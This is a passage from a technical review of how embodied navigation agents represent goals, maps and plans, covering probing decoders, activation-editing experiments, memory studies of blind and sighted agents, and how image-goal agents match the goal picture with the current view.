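| Which of the 16 goal categories are in view | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Goal visible and within 1 m | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Distance to a goal closer than 5 m, in five classes | 0.29 | 0.31 |

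The agent did better with less decodable information about other objects. This is a stronger result than a decoder alone could give, because the bottleneck changed the agent and its performance changed too. The improvement is somewhat surprising, since other objects help indicate where a target might be. Perhaps the agent needs only the general look of a room to judge that. The bottleneck also made its movements smoother and its episodes shorter, which may account for part of the gain.

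The figures for the goal itself are less impressive. An accuracy of 0.92 for visibility is hard to judge without knowing how often the goal was visible. If it was visible in a tenth of the frames, a decoder that always answered "no" would score 0.90. The accuracy of 0.31 for distance means that the decoder recovered only a rough estimate, since random guessing among five equally common classes would score 0.20. Eftekhar and colleagues also applied their decoders before the recurrent memory, so the results show what the agent extracts from the current image, not what it remembers once the goal is out of sight. The same limit applies to the relative-pose probes that Monaci and colleagues applied to the visual encoders of image-goal agents.

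Newer object-goal agents such as *PoliFormer* (2024) replace the recurrent network with a transformer, which can access its earlier inputs directly. As of October 2026, no study appears to have repeated the iSEE tests on such an agent.

### Editing the goal inside a network

Removing units can show that an agent needs its goal information, but changing that information and watching the agent go somewhere else is more convincing. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) did this with a network that steers a mouse towards cheese. Eleven of its channels, each a grid of values laid over the image of the maze, responded to the cheese. In 100 mazes without cheese, the experimenters raised the activity of these channels at a chosen spot, and the mouse often went there. Editing all eleven channels worked better than editing one, so the goal information was spread over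 several parts of the network. The edit was less reliable for spots further from the route to the top-right corner, the direction the network already favoured.

This case was relatively easy because the network's input showed the whole maze from above, so each place in the maze corresponded to a place in each channel. A PointNav or ObjectNav agent receives one view at a time and has no such grid in its recurrent memory. Nobody appears to have redirected one of these agents by editing its stored goal.

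The closest recent work on navigation studies transformers that follow written directions such as "go down the stairs and turn right". Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, edited two such models. In one, they found neurons associated with direction words and held them at fixed values. Favouring "left" over "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%, in a test of only five episodes. In the other, they added a vector that made the model write out its reasoning before acting. It did so 100% of the time at the strongest setting, compared with at most 3% with random vectors.

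They also tried the reasoning vector on a real robot. The unmodified model went first, and an operator switched the vector on whenever it failed. Success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%, consistent with 16 successes in 43 trials followed by 16 recoveries from the 27 failures. They report no trials in which the robot tried again without the vector, so the second attempt itself may account for some of the recoveries. Both edits changed how the model moved or reasoned without giving it a new destination.

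The memory of these models consists of past camera images, so Makowski and colleagues could also damage it directly by blurring them. Blurring up to about half of the images did little harm. With 90% blurred, the success rate fell from 56.0% to 35.8% in one model and from 58.2% to 15.7% in another. Yet the second model's individual actions had changed relatively little when the researchers blurred its memory along a fixed route. The effect of an edit on the next action is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent will still reach its goal.

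Experiments on robot arms suggest that redirecting a large model will be difficult even when a decoder can read its goal. *STAGE* (2026) describes a preliminary test on OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into arm movements. A decoder could read the intended target from the model's internal state. But when the experimenters replaced that state at one layer with the state from an instruction naming a different target, the model's action shifted towards the one for the new target in only 37 of 100 cases. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), vectors for "red" and "yellow" did not consistently steer a robot towards chips of that colour, and their effects overlapped with those of random vectors. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

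One reason may be that these networks hold the same information at many layers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model that had to choose moves towards a goal position. Replacing the model's internal state at a single layer with one from a situation in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing the states at all layers at once always changed it, but that is close to running the model on the other situation, so it reveals little about where the goal is stored.

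A linear decoder can also fail on a network that still holds information needed for steering. In *LCLA* (2026), one network received the true geometry of the scene, and another learned to predict the first network's internal state from images and language. A linear decoder recovered the goal's relative position perfectly from the first network's state and hardly at all from the second's. Yet when both states were fed to the same action layer, the resulting actions agreed on steering direction 84.3% of the time. The second network had kept much of the information it needed for steering, but not as coordinates the decoder could read. The same could be true of an object-goal agent whose memory shows no clear distance or direction to the target.

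Memory edits are also harder to interpret in standard point-goal agents, because these agents receive their goal again at every step. If an experimenter wrote a false goal into the memory of one of the iSEE agents, the sensor would supply the true distance and direction at the next step. The edit would be a better test in an agent that receives its coordinates only once, at the start, and has to remember them. In ObjectNav, an experimenter could edit the memory after the agent has seen a chair and lost sight of it. If the edit sent the agent to a different corner of the room, it would show that the agent had stored the chair's location and was using it.

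## Whether sighted agents hold maps and plans in memory

Most navigation agents have cameras, so the map result for blind agents would matter more if it also applied to sighted ones. Wijmans and colleagues suggest that it does, presenting their findings as an explanation of why sighted networks without a built-in map navigate so well. Their own test of a sighted agent was inconclusive, but Janny and colleagues later recovered what looks like a good map from the memory of a robot with cameras.

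### A depth-camera agent with an unclear map

The memory transplant doesn't work as a test on sighted agents. The DD-PPO agent already takes nearly the shortest route, so a second agent that starts with its memory has almost no room to improve. Wijmans and colleagues could have given the sighted agent's memory to a blind probe agent, which does have room to improve, but they don't report trying this.

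They relied on the floor-plan decoder instead. They trained it on a depth-camera DD-PPO agent's memories from Gibson buildings and tested it in Gibson buildings that the agent had not trained in. The control was again a network with random weights.

The researchers' two measures disagree. On intersection over union, the overlap measure from the blind-agent study, they write that the untrained network outperformed the trained one, "40.1% vs. 42.9%". Read in that order, the figures give the untrained network the lower score, so either the verb or the order is wrong. The untrained network probably scored 42.9% and the trained agent 40.1%, because the researchers call the results mixed, and they would not be mixed if the trained agent had scored higher on both measures.

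The other measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of free cells and the share of blocked cells that the decoder marks correctly. The trained agent scored 61.8% and the untrained network 53.1%.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a map has 100 cells, of which 40 are free. A decoder that marks every cell as free has an overlap of 40%, because the marked and truly free areas share 40 cells and together cover 100. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, since it gets every free cell right and every blocked cell wrong. A second decoder finds 24 of the 40 free cells and wrongly marks 22 of the 60 blocked cells as free. Its balanced accuracy is 62%, but its overlap is 24/62, or 39%. The first decoder therefore has the higher overlap, although only the second has learned anything about the layout.

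Balanced accuracy is therefore the better measure here, because no constant guess can score above 50%. By that measure, the trained agent's memory contains a little information about the layout that the untrained network's lacks. Wijmans and colleagues conclude only that a sighted agent's map, if it has one, is considerably harder to decode than a blind agent's.

The untrained control network also scored higher on overlap here, at about 40%, than in the blind-agent study, where it scored 12.5%. This is probably partly because an untrained sighted network passes on traces of its latest depth images, from which a decoder can draw the nearby walls, while an untrained blind network passes on only coordinates. The buildings also differed between the studies. Without the control, the sighted agent's result would have looked like a success, because its overlap was higher than the trained blind agents'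 32.5%.

Wijmans and colleagues explain the weak result with their conjecture that maps develop only when an agent has no easier way to succeed in training. Sight may provide an easier way, since an agent can steer from one visible opening to the next. They didn't test the conjecture. A test would need a series of agents with progressively poorer sight, for example with depth cameras of decreasing range.

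They also mention that a sighted agent may store a sparser record, such as which places connect to which, and rely on its camera for the exact position of the walls. A decoder trained to draw a floor plan from such a memory could score poorly even if the agent used the memory all the time.

### A local map in a robot's memory

Janny and colleagues' fast-moving robot, described earlier, has a colour camera and four depth sensors. The depth sensors supply a ring of range readings like a lidar's. The robot's memory is a two-layer GRU with 1,024 units per layer.

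The researchers used simulated HM3D buildings to train a decoder to draw an occupancy map of the 3 m square around the robot from this memory. They applied it in their own test building, first in simulation and then with memories recorded on the real robot. They laid the small maps from 14 episodes over the building's floor plan, using the robot's own position estimates to place them. They reported that the combined map matched the real layout very well, even around doors and transparent walls.

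That is a good result for transfer from simulation to a real robot, but it is weaker evidence of a remembered map. The sides of a 3 m square are only 1.5 m from the robot, so the range readings contain most of what the decoder has to draw. Janny and colleagues describe no untrained control, so we can't tell how much of the map could be decoded from a random network given the same readings, though the result for the depth-camera agent suggests it could be a lot.

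The errors suggest the same conclusion. They were large in the zone that the depth sensors do not cover. A robot has usually seen that zone a moment earlier, from slightly further back, so an accumulated map should often include it.

The building-wide map doesn't show that the robot remembers the building either. Software outside the network placed each small map at the right position and combined hundreds of overlapping views, which averaged out some errors. The network only needed information about the robot's immediate surroundings at each moment.

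### How both results can hold

The two decoding experiments asked for very different things:

| | Depth-camera agent, Wijmans and colleagues | Robot, Janny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Area decoded | Everything within 2.5 m of any place visited | 3 m square around the robot |
| Frame | Fixed for the whole episode | Centred on the robot |
| Memory used | The final one, at the end of the episode | Memories from along the route |
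| Sensors | Depth camera, GPS+Compass | Colour camera, range readings, two position estimates |
| Measure | Overlap and balanced accuracy | Accuracy at each position around the robot |
| Control | Untrained network | None described |

On a straight 10 m route, the region within 2.5 m of the path covers about 70 m², while the robot's square covers 9 m². To draw the larger region, the decoder needs to recover rooms that the agent left long ago, all in one fixed frame. An agent that remembers only its recent surroundings would do well in the robot test and badly in the other.

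How much of a map can be decoded may also depend on when the memory is read. Wijmans and colleagues read it at the end of the episode, when a sighted agent no longer needs the layout. They could still decode maps from the blind agents' memory at that point, but a sighted agent might have held more of a map halfway along the route.

Training gave the robot another reason to represent nearby walls. Each collision reduced its reward by 0.1, and because it cannot stop instantly, it has to react before it reaches a wall. Avoiding collisions this way does not require a record of the whole route.

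In the memory-reset tests described earlier, the robot still usually reached the goal when its memory covered only 3 s, or about nine decisions, which suggests that it needs little history on most routes. Blind agents, by contrast, benefited from hundreds of steps of memory. The comparison is loose because each reset also gave the robot fresh goal coordinates, but it fits the conjecture that sight provides much of what an agent would otherwise need a map for. Janny and colleagues attribute the failures under frequent resets to the robot forgetting which areas it had explored and getting stuck, so some routes probably require a longer memory.

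Researchers could test directly whether sighted agents remember layouts by making the robot's decoder draw places outside the sensors' current range, such as the room the robot left 20 s earlier. An untrained network on the same route would be the control. If the decoder could draw these places only from the trained agent's memory, that would be good evidence that sighted agents remember layouts.

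### Predicting where the robot will go

A plan concerns the future, so Janny and colleagues also tried to decode the robot's later positions from its present memory. They recorded 500,000 simulated episodes, used 80% of them for training, and trained decoders to predict the position up to 20 steps ahead, or about 6 s. Over 39,000 trajectories in unfamiliar buildings, three kinds of decoder had these errors:

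| Decoder | What it used | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Present memory | 0.77 m |
| Agent's own recurrent network, run forward | Present memory, with a trained network in place of future observations | 0.56 m |
| Linear with extra inputs | Present memory, the goal and a later action | 0.44 m |

The simulated robot can cover about 6 m in that time, so all three errors are fairly small. The researchers argue that such accuracy requires the memory to contain a model of how the robot moves, and also a plan, because the robot's future position depends on actions it has not yet taken.

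The 0.44 m figure may not reflect memory alone, because that decoder also receives the action taken at step 19 when it predicts the position 20 steps ahead. Janny and colleagues stress that no decoder has access to later observations, but the robot chose that action in response to them. The action can indicate, for example, that the robot will be turning left by then or will have stopped. The 0.77 m error of the plain linear decoder is the cleanest measure of what the memory itself contains.

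A decoder could reach even that accuracy without a stored plan. The agent receives the robot's speed as an input, and training forced its memory to contain the goal's current direction. In a corridor, a decoder with this information can predict the next few seconds quite well by assuming the robot will continue towards the goal. The decoder also learned from hundreds of thousands of episodes how this agent tends to behave, so it may be predicting the agent's choices from its situation rather than reading a choice the agent has already made.

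The researchers could test how much this explains by training the same decoder on the robot's current speed, range readings and goal direction, without the memory. They report no such comparison, and no chance baseline like the one in the blind-agent study.

Junctions where two routes are about equally good offer a sharper test, because the present situation doesn't determine which one the robot will take. If a decoder could predict the choice from the robot's memory, the memory would have to contain some sign of it. In the example trajectories of Janny and colleagues, some of the predicted turns match turns the robot later made. This suggests that the memory may contain such a sign, but they show only four trajectories.

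### Value estimates and long routes

PPO also trains a critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward. Janny and colleagues examined these predictions, called value estimates, during one episode in a crowded building. The robot had two possible routes and chose the slightly longer one, which led through a door. People were blocking the door, so the robot turned south to look for another way, and the value estimate fell. The robot then tried to go north, but glass panels blocked it and the estimate became negative. When the robot turned back, the estimate jumped. The robot returned to the blocked door, tried the other one and reached the goal.

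These values estimate the reward still to come rather than the robot's closeness to success, so they normally fall as it approaches its goal. The reward is 1 for each metre of progress, plus 2.5 for arriving and minus 0.01 per step. Ignoring discounting, the estimate should be 10 + 2.5 − 0.3 = 12.2 for a robot that is 10 m from the goal and expected to take 30 steps along the shortest route. It should be only 2.5 for a robot about to stop at the goal, which is where the estimate ended in this episode.

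A negative estimate is more informative. Even in a dead end, a robot that follows the shortest way out earns reward for nearly every step, so a critic that predicted this behaviour would estimate a positive total. The negative value suggests that the critic predicted the robot would keep going the wrong way or fail, and the jump suggests that this prediction changed when the robot turned round. Janny and colleagues interpret the jump as replanning. They add that the critic computes its estimate from the memory, so the memory must contain the information the critic uses.

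This is evidence that the memory contains information about the agent's prospects beyond its next action, but only weak evidence that it contains a route plan. A value estimate is a single number, so it cannot specify which door to try next, and the researchers acknowledge that it does not provide the agent's long-term plan. The jump could also have a more local cause, such as a clear corridor coming into view as the robot turned. The researchers analysed only one episode, which they chose after the fact.

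They also compared the real robot's moves in 60 episodes with those of an expert planner, which had the building's floor plan and could calculate the travel time from any point to the goal. The robot's moves agreed with the planner's near doors and other bottlenecks, but less so in narrow passages, where the robot often failed to carry out the movement, and on the long detour, which it never completed. Going through a door efficiently is a local skill, while the detour required the robot to move away from the goal for a long time.

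Janny and colleagues report no evidence of correct long-term plans. Their main illustration is the "tunnel vision" episode described earlier. It is the only such case they document, so it shows that the failure happens but not how often. Together with the position decoding, the episode suggests that the agent anticipates its movements over a few seconds and chooses longer routes by trying them.

### A maze agent that sees nine cells

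In a grid world, researchers can restrict sight much more tightly and intervene on the memory more easily. Jin and Jia's maze agent has a 3 by 3 view, so it sees more than the blind agents but less than the robot. Its memory is a GRU with 128 units. About 30% of the cells in each maze are obstacles, and the researchers discard mazes without a connected route.

They trained it by artificial evolution. In each round, they made 100,000 slightly altered copies of the network, tested them in 200 new mazes, and moved the network's weights towards those of the better copies. They scored each copy by the length of its final successful path. This score doesn't reward each step towards the goal, so it reveals less about the goal's location than the progress rewards used for point-goal agents.

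To compare memory with behaviour, Jin and Jia turned each path into a 21 by 21 pixel image that is brightest along the path and fades on either side. They then used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for successive pairs of weighted sums, one of memory units and one of pixels, that rise and fall together. This produced the ten strong correlations mentioned earlier.

The control is confusing because the text reports correlations of only 0.1 to 0.2 for random networks, while the figure shows a baseline network with strong correlations in the first three pairs and weak ones after that. The researchers had constrained part of that network's state to produce particular actions and randomised the rest. The first three correlations may therefore reflect little more than the agent's actions, and the later pairs are better evidence that training added other information to the agent's memory.

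The interventions are more convincing. An agent normally took about 250 steps to settle on a good route in a new maze. Jin and Jia replaced its memory with one taken from an agent that was already following the best route, and varied which parts they transferred:

| Memory given to the agent | Typical steps to settle on a route |
|---|---|
| Its own | 250 |
| Complete memory from the best route | 50 |
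| Strongly correlated directions only, the rest random | 50 |
| Strongly correlated directions random, the rest intact | 250 |

The correlated directions were therefore enough to produce the improvement, and the rest of the memory contributed little. Neither study of sighted agents in buildings includes a test this direct.

It is less clear what information these directions contain. The images show the path but not the obstacles, and Jin and Jia did not decode a map of the maze. They note that some of the relevant pixels corresponded to obstacle locations, but a good path avoids obstacles, so an image of the path already gives some information about where the obstacles are.

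Their own analysis gives a reason to suspect that the agent stores a route. After several trips, the agent's position and memory often repeated the same loop. When the researchers started the network from random memory states and fed it a fixed sequence of observations from a good route, it could return to the same loop without access to the real maze. A network that has learned to cycle through one sequence of actions could do this without storing anything about the cells on either side of the route.

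Blocking a cell on the learned route would help separate the two explanations. An agent with a map should switch to the next-best route if it has already seen the cells on that route, whereas an agent with a stored route would have to explore again. Jin and Jia don't report this test. They acknowledge that their mazes are small and static, and that they studied only one type of recurrent network.

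### A language model with the whole grid in view

At the other extreme, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, a full view of each grid it had to navigate. The grid was written as text, with one token per cell, and showed every wall, the model's position and the goal. The model chose one move at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide and ranged from completely open to maze-like. The researchers generated ten grids for each combination of size and wall density and ran the model ten times on each grid.

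The model chose fewer optimal moves as the grids became larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not relying on a habit such as moving towards one corner. It could also complete a task in stages, collecting the key and reaching the goal every time a locked door blocked the way. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs.

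They then trained decoders on the model's internal activations and found a coarse map with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal. The encoding was non-linear, so a decoder limited to weighted sums of the activations cannot recover it fully. The model's moves were broadly consistent with the decoded information, but, as described earlier, replacing the activations at a single layer never changed its move.

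The map was coarse even though the exact layout was in the input. The model can look up a wall in the text at any time, so it has little need for a precise copy in its activations. Wijmans and colleagues similarly suggest that a sighted agent stores a sparse record and gets the details from its camera.

The researchers could also decode plans several moves long. The model's activations contained more information about the layout and later moves before it wrote out its reasoning, and more about the next move afterwards. A decoder applied only at the moment of action could therefore miss a plan that was present shortly before, and the same may be true of robots.

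The decoded map isn't evidence of memory, however, because the model received the whole grid and didn't have to remember anything out of view. A grid that showed only nearby cells would test memory better. The researchers avoided such grids partly because language models, including frontier ones, performed poorly in them and often retraced their steps, which makes it hard to tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

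## How image-goal agents get a direction from a picture

An image-goal agent gets its direction by comparing the goal picture with its current view. Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End (Instance)-Image Goal Navigation through Correspondence as an Emergent Phenomenon*, consider this comparison one of the main bottlenecks of the task. They note that for several years the best agents made the comparison easier by using panoramas, each built from four camera images taken 90° apart. Research has recently moved to a harder version of the task, in which the agent has only a narrow forward view, as many robots do.

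### From matched points to a heading

Suppose the agent's depth camera shows a lamp 4 m ahead and 2 m to the left, and a door frame 4 m ahead and 0.5 m to the right. In the current view, the lamp is 27° left of centre and the door frame is 7° right. In the goal picture, the lamp is also 27° left, but the door frame is 37° right. For simplicity, assume the goal picture was taken facing the same way as the agent's camera.

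The goal camera must then lie on a line through the lamp at the first angle and on a line through the door frame at the second. These lines cross 2 m ahead of the agent and 1 m to its left. The agent should head 27° to the left, straight towards the lamp, which is why the lamp's position in the image hasn't changed. If the goal camera's heading is also unknown, a third matched point is usually enough to determine both its position and heading. Practical systems use many more points because some matches are wrong.

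If the two pictures share no points, there are no lines whose crossing could give the goal's direction. Bono and colleagues measure the overlap as "visibility", the share of the goal picture's patches that appear in the current view. High visibility suggests the goal is near and its estimated direction is usable, while low visibility suggests the agent should explore elsewhere.

Visibility depends on which picture is the goal. If the goal picture is a close-up of a chair and the agent sees the whole chair from across the room, visibility can be 100%. If the goal picture is the wide view and the agent sees only a close-up of the chair, visibility is low.

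### Early agents that memorised rooms

An agent can also reach a pictured goal by memorising where each view is seen from. *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2016) trained an agent that moved through AI2-THOR rooms in 0.5 m steps and 90° turns, so each room was a small grid of positions. The agent had no recurrent memory and received only its last four camera frames and the goal picture.

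Two identical branches of the network compressed the frames and the goal picture to 512 numbers each, and another layer combined the results. The combined output then passed through a separate set of layers for each room, trained only on the goals in that room.

After 100 million training frames, the agent needed 211 steps on average to reach its goals, compared with 18 for the shortest path and 2,744 for a random walk. A version in which all rooms shared one set of layers needed 582 steps. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the separate layers capture each room's layout. In both this agent and the blind agents that learned a single building in global coordinates, training stored the layout in the network's weights.

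Tests with new goals support this reading. In a familiar room, the agent succeeded more often when a new goal was close to one from training, and it either arrived quickly or failed completely. In unfamiliar rooms, the version with shared layers did worse than chance. The full version needed newly trained layers before it could navigate there.

Zhu and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.62 between the distance separating two views in the room and the distance between their compressed codes, which they interpret as a "rough map of the environment". But neighbouring views show much of the same furniture, so even an untrained comparison layer might produce some correlation, and they don't report testing one. Each code describes a single image, so the correlation doesn't show that the agent built up a map as it moved.

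### What each way of combining the pictures can match

An agent in an unfamiliar building cannot rely on memorised views, so it has to compare the goal picture with its current camera view. How easily its network can match points between the two pictures depends on where in the network it combines them.

- **Late fusion**, the design of Zhu and colleagues, compresses each picture separately and then joins the results. The network can easily detect that both pictures contain a sofa. To get a direction, it also needs to know where the sofa is in each picture, and compression may have discarded that.
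- **Channel stacking** lays one picture over the other. Each has three colour channels, so the network receives a single image with six. A filter in the first layer compares the same small area in both pictures. If a table corner is on the left in one picture and on the right in the other, the network can match the two only in later layers, where each unit covers a larger area.
- **Cross-attention** divides both pictures into patches and calculates how strongly each patch in one should draw on each patch in the other. In the agent of Bono and colleagues, each picture has 49 patches, which gives 2,401 possible pairs. A single layer can match the table corner wherever it appears.

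*FGPrompt* and some other agents add a step called SpaceToDepth, which folds each 4 by 4 block of pixels into extra channels. Each filter then covers a wider area, which might help channel stacking match points that are further apart.

### Learning to compare views before learning to navigate

Cross-attention makes matching possible, but navigation reward alone may not teach it. Bono and colleagues therefore trained the comparison network on two other tasks first. Their agent, DEBiT, also has a smaller network that takes only the current view as input and learns from reward to handle things like walls and exits.

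The first task, cross-view completion, hides part of one picture, and the network has to fill it in using the visible part and a second picture of the same scene from another position. If a piece of a chair is missing, finding that piece in the second picture helps the network fill it in. This training used 1.8 million pairs of simulated pictures and needed no information about where the cameras were.

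In the second task, the network predicted the goal camera's displacement and rotation relative to the current camera, and how much of the goal picture was visible. The simulator supplied the correct answers for about 69 million pairs. Pose errors counted only when more than 20% of the goal picture was visible, because otherwise the network would have learned to guess. The researchers then froze the comparison network and trained the rest of the agent with a reward for getting closer to the goal.

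For the version with 55 million parameters in its comparison network, they tested each task separately:

| Earlier training | Poses correct to within 1 m and 10° | Navigation success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not measured | 6.8% |
| Cross-view completion | Not measured | 65.7% |
| Relative pose and visibility | 39.7% | 23.6% |
| Both | 92.5% | 81.2% |

Training the network to fill in missing parts of pictures helped navigation far more than training it directly on relative pose, though combining the two worked best. Pose training alone did not even teach pose very well. The hard part seems to be finding which parts of the two pictures correspond, and the completion task gives the network much more practice at that.

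The researchers looked for such matches by drawing lines between the patches with the strongest cross-attention. In their examples, the lines join the same parts of a scene despite changes in angle and distance. They call this correspondence emergent because nobody had labelled matching patches. The examples are persuasive, but the researchers don't report what share of the strongest links is correct, which they could have measured with the simulator's depth images. They also don't test whether the agent fails when these links are disrupted.

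Once pose estimates were fairly accurate, making them more accurate improved navigation only slightly. The smallest network got 80.3% of poses right, and its agent succeeded in 79.3% of episodes. The largest got 97.5% right, and its agent succeeded in 82.0%. A rough direction may be enough when the agent can correct its course as it approaches and only has to stop within 1 m of the goal.

The agent also uses more than the predicted pose. When Bono and colleagues gave an agent only the pose and visibility instead of the comparison network's richer output, it reached just 20% success during training. The paper doesn't make clear whether that agent also lost its separate information about obstacles.

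Adding small trainable layers, called adapters, to the largest network raised success from 82.0% to 94.0% and SPL from 59.6% to 71.7%. The researchers doubt that better pose estimates explain the gain and suggest that the adapters pass on other useful information.

Late fusion can also work well with enough pretraining. Bono and colleagues list 82.0% success for OVRL-v2, a late-fusion agent with a large pretrained vision network, the same rate as their own largest agent without adapters. Monaci and colleagues note that OVRL-v2 did better with a compression layer than with averaging over the whole image. Averaging discards where things are, so the compression layer may preserve positions that late fusion otherwise tends to lose.

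### Whether reward alone teaches relative pose

Results from agents trained only with navigation reward seemed to cast doubt on the need for this preparation. *FGPrompt* (2023) compared several ways of combining the pictures early in the network and found that simple channel stacking worked best. Its small network reached about 92% success without pretraining, nearly matching DEBiT.

Monaci and colleagues compared the designs under identical conditions, with 500 million training steps and the same 14 unfamiliar Gibson buildings. They trained each agent twice, once with sliding along walls allowed and once without it. They then froze the visual encoders and trained decoders to predict the goal camera's relative pose from the encoders' output. The last two columns show how often a decoder was correct to within 2 m and 20° on pairs of pictures with enough overlap.

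| Design | Success, sliding on | Success, sliding off | Poses decoded, sliding on | Poses decoded, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | 13.8% | 12.8% | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Late fusion with SpaceToDepth | 12.5% | 13.2% | 29.6% | 28.5% |
| Channel stacking | 83.2% | 44.6% | 29.3% | 26.9% |
| Channel stacking with SpaceToDepth | 83.6% | 31.7% | 41.6% | 31.9% |
| Cross-attention, reward only | 0% | 0% | Not tested | Not tested |
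| Cross-attention, pretrained | 90.5% | 81.7% | 96.8% | 96.8% |

(The pretrained encoder stayed frozen, so its pose score is the same in both columns.)

The researchers found that *FGPrompt*'s code leaves sliding on, Habitat's default, and confirmed this by running the code. Five other projects they checked had turned sliding off. The pretrained cross-attention agent leads *FGPrompt*'s design by 7 points with sliding on and by 50 with it off, so most of the apparent success of small networks trained by reward alone depended on this setting.

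Sliding makes the task easier, but training with it also seems to help agents learn visual skills. The channel-stacking agent trained with sliding succeeded in 54.6% of episodes when tested without it, compared with 31.7% for the agent trained without sliding. Another 100 million steps of training without sliding raised the first agent's success rate to 65.7%.

Monaci and colleagues suggest that agents that cannot slide get stuck so often that they rarely reach the goal during training. They therefore see few views that overlap with the goal picture and get little practice at comparing the two. The pretrained agent's results support this explanation, because it could already compare views and gained nothing from training with sliding. It succeeded in 59.5% of episodes after training with sliding and 81.7% after training without it.

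Training on reward alone teaches an encoder a little about relative pose. A decoder recovered 41.6% of poses from the best reward-trained encoder, a modest gain over the 22.9% recovered from the encoder of an agent that never reached its goal in one of the transfer experiments. The figures were 34.0% and 38.6% for two vision networks that processed each picture separately and had never received navigation reward.

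Monaci and colleagues report a clear correlation between pose decoding and navigation success. For the 12 encoders in their table that learned from reward, it works out at about 0.67, though some success rates come from tests with sliding and others without.

One pair of agents doesn't fit the pattern. With sliding on, plain channel stacking succeeded in 83.2% of episodes and late fusion with SpaceToDepth in 12.5%, but the decoders recovered almost the same share of poses for both, 29.3% and 29.6% respectively. An agent can apparently reach a pictured goal even when a decoder can't recover an accurate relative pose. It may only need to detect whether the goal is to the left or right, or whether its view becomes more like the goal image as it moves.

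### Matching as a separate module

The instance version makes the comparison harder because the two cameras differ. In the later tests by Krantz and colleagues, the robot's camera covered 42° horizontally, while goal cameras could cover 60° to 120°. A chair seen from the same distance therefore fills 1.5 to 4.5 times as much of the image's width in the robot's view as in the goal picture.

The benchmark's first agent used late fusion and learned only from reward. Krantz and colleagues trained it for 3.5 billion steps, and it performed well in the training buildings but succeeded in only 5.5% of episodes in new ones. OVRL-v2, also trained on this task, later succeeded in 85.0% of episodes in the training buildings but only 24.8% in new ones.

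The modular system of 2023, described earlier, succeeded in 56.1% of episodes without any training for the task. A pretrained network called SuperPoint picks out distinctive points in each picture and describes each one with 256 numbers, and another, SuperGlue, pairs them up. The researchers set the recognition threshold using 2,270 goal pictures of 121 objects. They also replaced parts of the system to see which mattered:

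| How the system recognises the object | How it locates the object | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Matched points | Matched points on the object | 56.1% |
| Matched points | Nearest object of the same category | 48.8% |
| Similarity of whole images, ResNet | Nearest object of the same category | 13.8% |
| Similarity of whole images, CLIP | Nearest object of the same category | 9.7% |
| True answer | Matched points on the object | 49.8% |
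| Matched points | True answer | 64.7% |
| True answer | True answer | 84.5% |

The second, third and fourth rows differ only in how the system recognises the object, and matching local points gave much better results. With whole-image similarity, about nine in ten episodes ran to the step limit, mostly because the robot never recognised its goal. This fits the poor results of late fusion in small reward-trained agents.

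Perfect recognition on its own lowered success from 56.1% to 49.8%. It identifies the object as soon as a single pixel is visible, when there may be too few good matches to locate it. Waiting for a strong match gives the system a better view for calculating the object's position.

DEBiT later did slightly better without an explicit matching module. Its success rate averaged 59.3% over the last five saved versions, with a best of 61.1%, and SPL improved clearly, from 23.3% to 33.5%. It needed adapters because it had been pretrained on image pairs from identical cameras, and Bono and colleagues found its performance unusable without the adapters. Camera mismatch may also explain why channel stacking, the best early-fusion method in *FGPrompt*, did worse on the instance task than a version that combined the pictures in the middle layers, because stacking works most directly when objects have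 similar sizes and positions in both pictures.

Krantz and colleagues also tested their system on a physical robot in an office and an apartment, using goal pictures taken with a phone. The robot couldn't see the goal at the start, and the shortest routes were 3 to 10 m long. It succeeded in seven of eight trials. That is encouraging, but eight trials are too few to measure reliability, since the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 47% to over 99%.

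### Missed goals and false matches

To find out why the modular system failed, Krantz and colleagues labelled 100 of its failed episodes in simulation:

| Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The robot saw the goal but did not recognise it | 41% |
| It recognised the goal where there was none | 23% |
| It never saw the goal in the time allowed | 13% |
| It placed the goal in the wrong position | 12% |
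| It could not plan a path | 11% |

Recognition errors caused almost two thirds of the failures. Some views are hard to match, such as when the goal picture shows the front of a sofa and the robot arrives behind it. Krantz and colleagues suggest that a robot could explore in a way that gives it views closer to the goal picture.

Matching the background can help a robot tell look-alike objects apart. In one episode, the robot found the right chair among several identical dining chairs because the system matched the surroundings as well as the chair. But background matches also caused many of the false recognitions, when the robot saw the right wall or shelf without the object. *Instance-aware Exploration-Verification-Exploitation for Instance ImageGoal Navigation* (2024) emphasizes telling similar objects apart, and its method checks a candidate before committing to it.

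Better matching cannot help when the picture could show more than one place, as with look-alike rooms or the bare walls in ordinary ImageNav. The instance benchmark reduces this problem by keeping only pictures that show more than 70% of the object's observable surface and in which the object fills enough of the frame. For the average chair, 17 of 178 candidate pictures passed these and related checks. Success rates on the benchmark therefore apply to fairly clear pictures, and a careless phone photo could be harder.

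### The right view from the wrong place

A good match can still leave the distance uncertain. Suppose a goal picture 112 pixels wide shows a window 8 m away that fills 28 pixels. From 1 m closer, it would fill 32, a difference that a network could easily miss. If the window were 2 m away, moving 1 m closer would double its width in the picture. Pictures of distant things therefore show the camera's direction much more precisely than its position along the line of sight.

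*AnyImageNav* (2026) tries to recover the exact camera pose, arguing that the usual 1 m tolerance is enough for finding an object but not for tasks such as grasping it. The system first looks for views that seem relevant to the goal picture. It then runs a geometry model only on those views, where a detailed comparison has a chance of working. The model matches the pictures pixel by pixel and checks its own result.

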